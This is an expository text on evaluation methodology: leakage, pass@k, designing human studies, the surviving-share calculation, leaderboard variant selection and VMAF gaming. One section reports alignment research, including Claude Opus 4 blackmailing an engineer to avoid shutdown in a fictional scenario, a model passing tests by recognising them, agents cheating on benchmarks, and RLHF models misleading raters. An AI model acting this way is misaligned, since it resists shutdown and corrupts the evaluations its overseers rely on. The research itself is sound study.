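Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorized answers. The evidence for the leak is good, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that the leak caused the whole gain. Long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and writing code without running it may help less with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorized answers inside Qwen, but it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which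 assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

The usual defence against leaks is to search the training data for test problems. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that a search for matching text misses paraphrased problems, and that developers can also adapt to a test by using it repeatedly to compare versions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items to find matching passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Even a thorough search can't find leaks in data it doesn't cover. In Qwen's case, the leak happened before the training being studied, so a search of the new training problems would have missed it.

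### New problems and repeated attempts

Problems written after the base model was trained can't have been in its training data. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 after training it with different rewards. On the 2024 problems, rewards based on true answers raised the score by 15.3 points, and random rewards raised it by 10.2. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model, rewards based on true answers did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

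This comparison is closer than the arithmetic one because both sets come from the same competition. But each set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and one year's problems may be harder than another's. Testing on new problems also doesn't remove the effects of format and practice. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the test problems were new but came from the same generator as the training problems.

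Repeated attempts answer a different question: could the base model already solve the problem, if not reliably? If it solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the share of $n$ problems that it solves at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time before training has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the trained model solves it every time, training has made an existing ability reliable. This is a real gain for a user who wants one answer, but it is a weaker result than teaching the model something new.

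The measure needs careful interpretation when guessing is easy, because sixteen random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 99% of the time. The measure also assumes someone can recognize the correct attempt, which a user often cannot. Bhatnagar made the same kind of comparison for image generators by searching through up to eight base images per prompt.

In their arithmetic experiment, Wu and colleagues used the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model as a baseline. After training with correct rewards, Qwen's average reward exceeded this baseline, but Llama's did not. Training on correct answers can therefore do more than make a model's best attempts more frequent, although the evidence comes from one model on one narrow type of problem.

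### Training on cases like the behaviour test

Developers also test whether a model behaves well when it has an opportunity to do harm. In one fictional scenario, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down. It also learns that the engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude why* that its model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials.

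In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to train misbehaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their main score was the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained the model on answers in which the AI resisted the temptation. In a second version, the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. In a third dataset, people described their own ethical problems and the AI advised them, rather than facing a dilemma itself.

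| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two versions have equally good scores, but the advice data generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated alignment assessment, a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of the audit, even though its training data was much less similar to the three tests.

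The quality of the answers may explain part of this difference, along with the greater distance between training and test. Claude had revised every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The answers to the similar dilemmas had not gone through the same process. A cleaner experiment would use equally careful answers in both datasets.

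Other material unlike the test also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), two models received alignment training on the same examples of good behaviour but learned different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

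The comparison between released models is less controlled because they differ in many ways, but the pattern matches the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test scenario can leave most of a problem in place and hide it, because the test that used to detect the problem no longer does.

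### Several benchmarks and a separate audit

Training against behaviour tests can produce broader improvement if the tests are varied enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it, saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. It never saw the test questions, but it knew which benchmarks were used for scoring.

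For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, as GenEval 2 does with the requirements in a prompt. Closing 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks gives a score of 32%, where an ordinary average would give 55%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

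Each kind of misbehaviour also had a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about:

| Misbehaviour | Gap closed on the optimized benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | InjecAgent |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | SciQ-uncertainty |
| Power seeking | 41% | MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking score |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Sycon-fp |
| Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench |
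| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% | StrongREJECT |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Privaci-GDPR |
| Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits |
| Reward hacking | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward-hacking score |
| Social bias | 60% | Bias-scene |

The percentages overestimate the improvement because each comes from the best of many methods, about 150 on average. The held-out results are better evidence. The top method for each kind of misbehaviour beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, though two of the ten are scores from MACHIAVELLI and may share its weaknesses.

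Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, an automated audit that holds open-ended conversations with a model. They had used scores on the held-out benchmarks to choose the methods for this stage, so they treated those benchmarks as a validation set and Petri as the final test. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found for training on similar dilemmas.

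In a later experiment with two larger models, the agents tried to improve the Petri scores, so Petri was no longer a held-out check. The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which the agent had built training data to imitate a scored benchmark or secretly used benchmark data.

### A sample of a skill and a sign of conduct

Overlap between training and test tasks matters more for behaviour tests than for mathematics tests because the two measure different things. A model that solves a new mathematics problem is using the skill the test measures. If the test problems are a representative sample of a larger set, the score estimates how often the model will solve problems from that set. The score is weaker evidence about other kinds of reasoning, but the ability to solve such problems is already useful.

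Developers test whether a model will resort to blackmail in a fictional company to learn how it will act in real situations that they cannot test safely or have not thought of. A good result is evidence about those situations only if the model behaves similarly when the scenario changes and when it does not look like a test. Training on the test scenario weakens that evidence, because the model may have learned how to act in that scenario and little else.

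A model can also pass a behaviour test by recognizing it as a test. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests partly because it recognized them as tests. Recognizing a mathematics test does not help a model solve the problems unless it has memorized the answers.

If a model never misbehaves in $n$ independent test scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in scenarios of the same kind is roughly $3/n$, or 1% for 300 scenarios. More trials lower this limit but do not make it apply to other kinds of scenarios, and the calculation requires the trials to be independent. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether evidence is sufficient, acknowledges both limitations. The researchers rated 40 answers per version of the model, but these came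 from only eight task templates. The training prompts belonged to the same families of tasks as the test, and no record shows that the individual training items differed from the test items.

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak. If the developer claims only that this jailbreak no longer works, new attempts with the same jailbreak are a fair test of that claim. A broader claim that the model has become safer needs tests in situations unlike those in training.

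## Running a human study and calculating how much of the gain survives

A second metric or judge can share errors with the reward, so measuring a gain usually requires people to rate the outputs. For years, researchers often ran these human studies badly or not at all. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generators, mostly from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen relied on automatic metrics alone. Of the 20 with a human study, only four stated how many people had rated each image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many had people rate fewer than 100 images per model.

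### Fixing the question first

Before anyone generates a test output, a team should write down one question that raters can answer, such as "On what share of prompts does the image show everything the prompt asks for?" This matches what GenEval is meant to measure, whereas "Is the new model better?" is too vague. The plan should also specify both models and their settings, the number of prompts, the rules for excluding a rater, and the one comparison that will count as the main result. The base model needs the settings people normally use, such as guidance for an image generator.

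Naming a single main test reduces the risk of a chance finding. If training had no effect, a team that ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Other comparisons are worth reporting as exploratory.

Bhatnagar recorded the plan for the Flow-GRPO study as a time-stamped entry in a private code repository. A public registry would have been better, because outsiders could then confirm the date. The plan required Bhatnagar to check the set-up before the main test, for example by reproducing the published GenEval scores to within 0.03 and looking at 50 images that the automatic judges had passed. All 50 were correct. The supplement lists every departure from the plan.

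### Choosing the prompts

A study needs prompts both in and outside the style of the training prompts, with separate results for each. The first group shows how well the model learned the trained skill, and the second shows how much ordinary users benefit from it. Bhatnagar's prompts all kept GenEval's wording, so a follow-up should add requests that users wrote themselves. The team should draw all the prompts at random, because hand-picked prompts tend to favor one model.

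The overall gain depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model gains 24 points on template prompts and 12 on users' prompts. An even mix gives a gain of 18 points, but if four fifths of real requests are like the users' prompts, users will see a gain of about 14.

### Choosing and instructing the raters

The same rater should judge both models' outputs for a prompt, so that a strict or generous rater affects both models alike. The raters should not know which model made which output, and the order should be random. Differences in image size, loudness or file format can reveal which model made an output, so the team has to remove them. The raters should not include authors or colleagues who know what result the team hopes to find.

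Careless raters make models look more alike than they are. Otani and colleagues had workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform rate the realism of 100 generated images and 100 real photographs from 1 to 5, and varied who could take part:

| Who could take part | Agreement | Generated images | Real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a good record on the platform | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
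| The same, in English-speaking countries only | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| Adults with the platform's "Master" status | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Every group rated images from the same pool, but the measured difference was twice as large in the most selective group as in the least selective. The least selective group was the fastest, with a median of 12 seconds per image compared with 25 for the Masters. In a before-and-after study, raters like these would make a real gain look smaller.

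The wording of the question matters almost as much. When Otani and colleagues asked about general quality with ordinary labels, agreement was 0.18. It rose to 0.39 when they asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and gave each answer a precise label. More exact wording also raised agreement on how well the image matched its caption, from 0.07 to 0.26.

### Agreement and the number of ratings

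Two raters who accept most images will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both accept 72% of the images, chance alone gives $0.72^2 + 0.28^2$, or about 60%. Agreement on 98 of 100 images then gives a kappa of 0.95. That is the figure Bhatnagar reports for the two main labellers. A third labeller agreed with one of them on 93 of another 100 images, a kappa of 0.84. High agreement shows that the question was clear, but two people can still make the same mistake.

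It is tempting to collect several ratings of every output. With $n$ prompts and $k$ ratings for each, the variance of the average difference between the models is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{k}\right)$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between raters on the same prompt. For a fixed budget of $B = nk$ ratings, this equals $(k\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_r^2)/B$, which is smallest when $k = 1$. As long as new prompts and outputs cost little, a fixed budget therefore goes further on new prompts than on repeat ratings. About 100 outputs with two ratings each are enough to estimate agreement. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so a team with only two or three raters should also check that each of them found a gain.

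Otani and colleagues tested how the number of prompts affects model rankings by drawing random subsets from 1,000 captions, 500 times for each subset size. They concluded that ranking their four models consistently took more than 100 prompts, though elsewhere in the paper they put the figure above 500. The number needed depends on how close the models are in performance.

### Ties

Raters need a way to say that two outputs are equally good, and the report has to say how often they used it. Suppose that in 400 comparisons people favour the new model 110 times and the old model 38 times, with 252 ties. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

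- The new model won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.
- Its win rate was 59%, counting each tie as half a win.
- It was at least as good as the old model in 90.5% of comparisons.

The old model was also at least as good as the new one in 72.5% of them. Publishing the three counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

### A study with 30 prompts and one rater

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in images. Their method, ThermoDPO, is meant to do this without damaging the rest of the picture. For the human study, one of the paper's authors compared ThermoDPO's images with those of each rival method on the first 30 test prompts, judging text accuracy and visual quality separately, with ties allowed. This rater generally preferred ThermoDPO on visual quality.

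Asking about text and visual quality separately was a good choice, and Han and colleagues disclose the other details in an appendix. But the study is weak evidence. With 30 prompts and no ties, a method has to win at least 21 comparisons for the result to be significant at the 5% level. An author has a stake in the outcome and may recognise the method's style even with the names hidden. The paper's sample images come from the first 20 prompts of the test set, so the rater may have already seen some of the images. Having only one rater also makes it impossible to measure agreement.

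### Calculating the surviving share

The surviving share compares the gain that people see, $G_H$, with the gain on the trained-on metric, $G_M$:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{G_H}{G_M}$$

The human gain and the metric gain must come from the same prompts and, ideally, the same outputs. Dividing Bhatnagar's human gain by the gain Liu and colleagues reported on GenEval would not show how much of the gain survives, because the prompts were different.

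Here is an invented example. A metric passes or fails each image, and after training on that metric, a model's pass rate rises by 30 points on 400 new prompts. Raters then accept or reject one image from each model for every prompt. On 110 prompts they accept only the new model's image, and on 38 only the old model's. On the other 252 they accept both or neither. The human gain is

$$G_H = \frac{110-38}{400} = 0.18$$

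or 18 points, and the surviving share is 18/30, or 60%.

To find the margin of error, give each prompt a value $d_i$. It is 1 if raters accept only the new image, −1 if they accept only the old one, and 0 for a tie. If $b$ prompts favour the new model and $c$ favour the old one, the average of $d_i$ is $(b-c)/n$. The square $d_i^2$ is 1 for every prompt without a tie, so its average is $(b+c)/n$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing it by $n$ gives the variance of the average. The standard error is therefore

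$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.37-0.0324}{400}} = 0.029$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 5.7 points here. The gain lies between 12.3 and 23.7 points, and dividing by 30 gives a surviving share between 41% and 79%. The interval depends heavily on the number of prompts:

| Prompts, same proportions | Human gain in points | Surviving share |
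|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.3 to 30.7 | 18% to 102% |
| 400 | 12.3 to 23.7 | 41% to 79% |
| 1,600 | 15.2 to 20.8 | 51% to 69% |

With 80 prompts, the study shows that the model improved, but the real share of the reported gain could be anywhere from less than a fifth to all of it. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many prompts.

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the margin of error. If people accepted 50% of the old model's images and 68% of the new model's, two separate sets of 400 prompts would give a margin of 6.7 points, instead of 5.7 with a shared set.

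These intervals treat the metric's gain as exact. If it has a standard error of its own, $\text{SE}_M$, an approximate standard error for the share $R$ is

$$\text{SE}_R = \frac{1}{G_M}\sqrt{\text{SE}_H^2 + R^2\,\text{SE}_M^2 - 2R\,\text{cov}(G_H, G_M)}$$

With $\text{SE}_M$ at 2.5 points and no covariance, the interval in the example widens slightly, to between 39% and 81%. A bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. The analyst draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with repeats, recalculates both gains and their ratio, and does this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the ratios.

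Rater errors can bias the surviving share as well as add noise to it. If raters accept a fraction $t$ of the correct outputs and $f$ of the wrong ones, and these rates are the same for both models, the gain they measure is $t-f$ times the true gain. With $t$ at 95% and $f$ at 10%, a measured gain of 18 points corresponds to a true gain of about 21, and the surviving share would be 71% rather than 60%.

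A share above 100% means the metric missed part of the improvement, and a negative share means people found the outputs worse. The ratio is useless when the metric's gain is small. If the metric rose by only two points, the same margin of 5.7 points would become a margin of 285 percentage points on the surviving share. In that case, it is better to report the two gains and their difference.

### When the scales differ

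A gain of one BLEU point has no obvious equivalent on a human scale from 0 to 6. One remedy is to find an improvement that has nothing to do with the metric, such as a larger model, and measure it on both scales. That improvement serves as a yardstick:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{G_H / G_M}{Y_H / Y_M}$$

where $Y_H$ and $Y_M$ are the yardstick's gains on the human scale and the metric. Suppose a larger model adds 4 points on the metric and 0.5 on the human scale, or 0.125 per point. Training on the metric then adds 6 points, which should be worth 0.75 to people. If they report a gain of 0.3, the surviving share is 40%. Both human gains are uncertain, and if each has a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from about 10% to 70%.

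In Google's translation experiment, the step from the phrase-based system to the neural one can serve as the yardstick. By that measure, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 to the human score, but the score fell by 0.02, so the surviving share is −14%. Under the earlier assumption about how much the ratings varied, the interval runs from about −75% to 50%. A larger version of the same neural system would have been a better yardstick, because BLEU compares similar systems more reliably.

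Bhatnagar's "exchange rate" can be compared between automatic judges and people without converting scales. It is the number of base images a user needs to match one image from the trained model, assuming someone always picks a correct image when there is one. The rate was 7.5 by the two automatic judges and about 8 by human labels, so they nearly agree, even though the judges overstated the gain in percentage points. Some of this agreement may be luck, because judging base images too strictly also increases the number needed to find an acceptable one.

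If people chose between pairs of outputs, you can also use the metric to pick a winner in each pair. Suppose the new model scores higher in 80% of the pairs and the old model in 20%, a net preference of 60 points. If people prefer the new model in 45% and the old one in 30%, their net preference is 15 points, a quarter of the metric's. This comparison tends to understate the surviving gain, because scores with decimal places almost never tie and even the smallest difference counts as a win.

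Otani and colleagues recommend reporting an effect size such as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the ratings and makes a small correction for sample size. An effect size is a good way to show whether a difference is large, but dividing the effect size for quality by the one for the score does not give the surviving share of the gain, because the two use different standard deviations. In the earlier calculation with equal variances for quality and error, best-of-16 raised the score by 1.77 standard deviations of the score and quality by 1.25 standard deviations of quality. The ratio is 71%, although only half of the gain was real.

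### What raters miss

Human judgement is an independent check only if training has not made faults in the outputs harder to see. Raters, like an automatic judge, may accept more wrong answers after training. The human score then rises even if the model has not improved.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that human raters judged a model's answers less accurately after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses a reward model. The raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For questions about a long story, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model was trained on a reward built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward model. For computer programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Most importantly, the raters accepted wrong answers much more often.

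Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference blog. The training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed for the answer. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design.

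Chandna and colleagues reran one of the settings with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. In this rerun, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had too little computing time to rerun the other settings, and they did not repeat the human study.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It has less bearing on the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned, for whatever reason, to sound convincing. A team running a human study can test for this problem by including outputs whose correctness it has established another way, such as by running the code or having an expert check the source. If raters accept a larger share of the trained model's wrong outputs than of the base model's, the gain measured by human ratings is too high. Giving raters the source text and more time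 also helps.

### When human preference was the reward

New human votes can show where a preference model such as PickScore or HPS misjudges what people like. But the new voters probably share the original voters' biases, such as a liking for long or confident answers, so their votes can't reveal those. If developers optimize for the votes themselves, human preference also becomes a metric the model was trained on.

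In April 2025, Meta entered a customised version of its language model Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers to their own question. It took second place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), but fell to fifth when the site adjusted for length and formatting. The standard version, which Meta had released to the public, ranked 32nd. The customised version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and the site's operator, LMArena, said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. Many models on the site have similar scores, so 30 places may overstate the difference. The votes were genuine, and another thousand votes on the same model would probably have confirmed its rank.

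Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. This is best-of-N selection by human votes. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

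Each of those scores had a margin of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high by luck. LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and noted that it fades as new votes arrive. It also objected that the much larger boosts simulated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. The objection has some force, since that paper gives a boost of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

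New votes remove the part of a score that comes from luck, but not the advantage of a variant that suits the voters' tastes, because the new voters have similar tastes. LMArena sees it as a benefit that the votes help developers find their best models. That view is fair if users elsewhere want what the site's voters want.

Singh and colleagues also tested what training on the site's data does. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, which uses questions from the site:

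| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that the language model GPT-4o judged these answers, so the result may not hold for human votes. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the gain wasn't real, because a multiple-choice test of knowledge can't show whether answers to open questions improved. The experiment does show that training on the site's questions improves a model's results on similar ones. Such training is possible even though users write new questions every day, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

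The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, if a developer tested a model before release, the model's score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. A developer who wants a model listed before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. These rules deal with lucky variants and with models that differ from the public version. But developers may still test several private variants and receive conversation data from those tests, so they can optimize for the voters.

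If preference was the training reward, the human study should measure something else. Raters can check each claim against a source, or try to complete a task with the model's help while the team records whether they succeed. If the team has to use preference votes, it can compare answers of similar length and format, since differences in these are the easiest ways to win votes.

### What to report

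A reader needs the following to judge a gain:

1. The table of what training and evaluation share, including the number of checkpoints and variants the developers tried.
2. Both gains on the same prompts, with intervals, and the surviving share.
3. The counts of wins, losses and ties, separately for prompts inside and outside the training templates.
4. Who the raters were, what they saw and were asked, how long they took, what they earned and how well they agreed.
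5. The date of the plan and every departure from it.
6. The individual ratings and outputs, so that others can repeat the analysis.

One sentence can report the main result of the invented example: "On 400 new prompts, the metric used in training rose by 30 points, and the share of images that blinded raters accepted rose by 18 points (95% interval 12 to 24), so about 60% of the gain survived (41% to 79%)."

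Averages should not mix trained-on and held-out metrics. Han and colleagues compared their methods by the average percentage gain over four metrics, one of which measured text accuracy, the training reward. They compared ThermoDPO with, among others, a simple method that trains only on the preferred images:

| Gain over the base model | ThermoDPO | Preferred images only |
|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (reward) | 47.5% | 25.4% |
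| GenEval | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| HPSv3 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Average of all four | 16.0% | 13.1% |
| Average of the three held-out metrics | 5.5% | 9.0% |

ThermoDPO has the higher average over all four metrics, but the average doesn't show that the simple method does better on every held-out metric. ThermoDPO may still be the better choice for someone who mainly needs legible text.

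### Keeping components out of training

Designers of an evaluation suite can make independent checks easier by withholding some prompts and at least one scorer. They need the private scorer because a model can learn a public scorer's quirks from any prompts. Preferably, it works differently from the public ones. The designers run it on submitted models and limit the number of submissions, because every score they return helps a developer choose the next version. Singh and colleagues propose allowing at most about three private variants at a time and permanently publishing every score. Outsiders cannot check a secret scorer for mistakes, so the designers can publish it after a year, say, and replace it.

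A designer can also change a metric so that it doesn't reward a known trick. Netflix did this with VMAF, which predicts how viewers would rate a compressed video by comparing it with the original. Developers tune video encoders, the programs that compress video, to raise this score, and sharpening the picture or increasing its contrast raises it easily. *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality* (2022) cites results from the developers of an encoder for the AV1 video format. They reached the same VMAF score with 37.91% less data by processing the video before compression, but saved only 4.69% by improving how the encoder allocated data.

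In 2020, Netflix added a variant of VMAF called NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which limits the credit for raising a picture's contrast above the original's. This makes it more useful for comparing how well encoders compress, though some viewers may like a sharper picture. A rise in VMAF without a similar rise in NEG suggests enhancement, so it helps to report both scores. According to *VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of Netflix's announcement, NEG is now on by default.

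NEG reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), researchers processed 22 videos to raise their scores. Increasing local contrast raised VMAF by up to 63%. Combining sharpening with brightness correction raised NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. Viewers mostly found the videos with higher VMAF scores no better than the unprocessed versions, or worse. NEG is also public, so encoder developers can tune for it as they did for VMAF.
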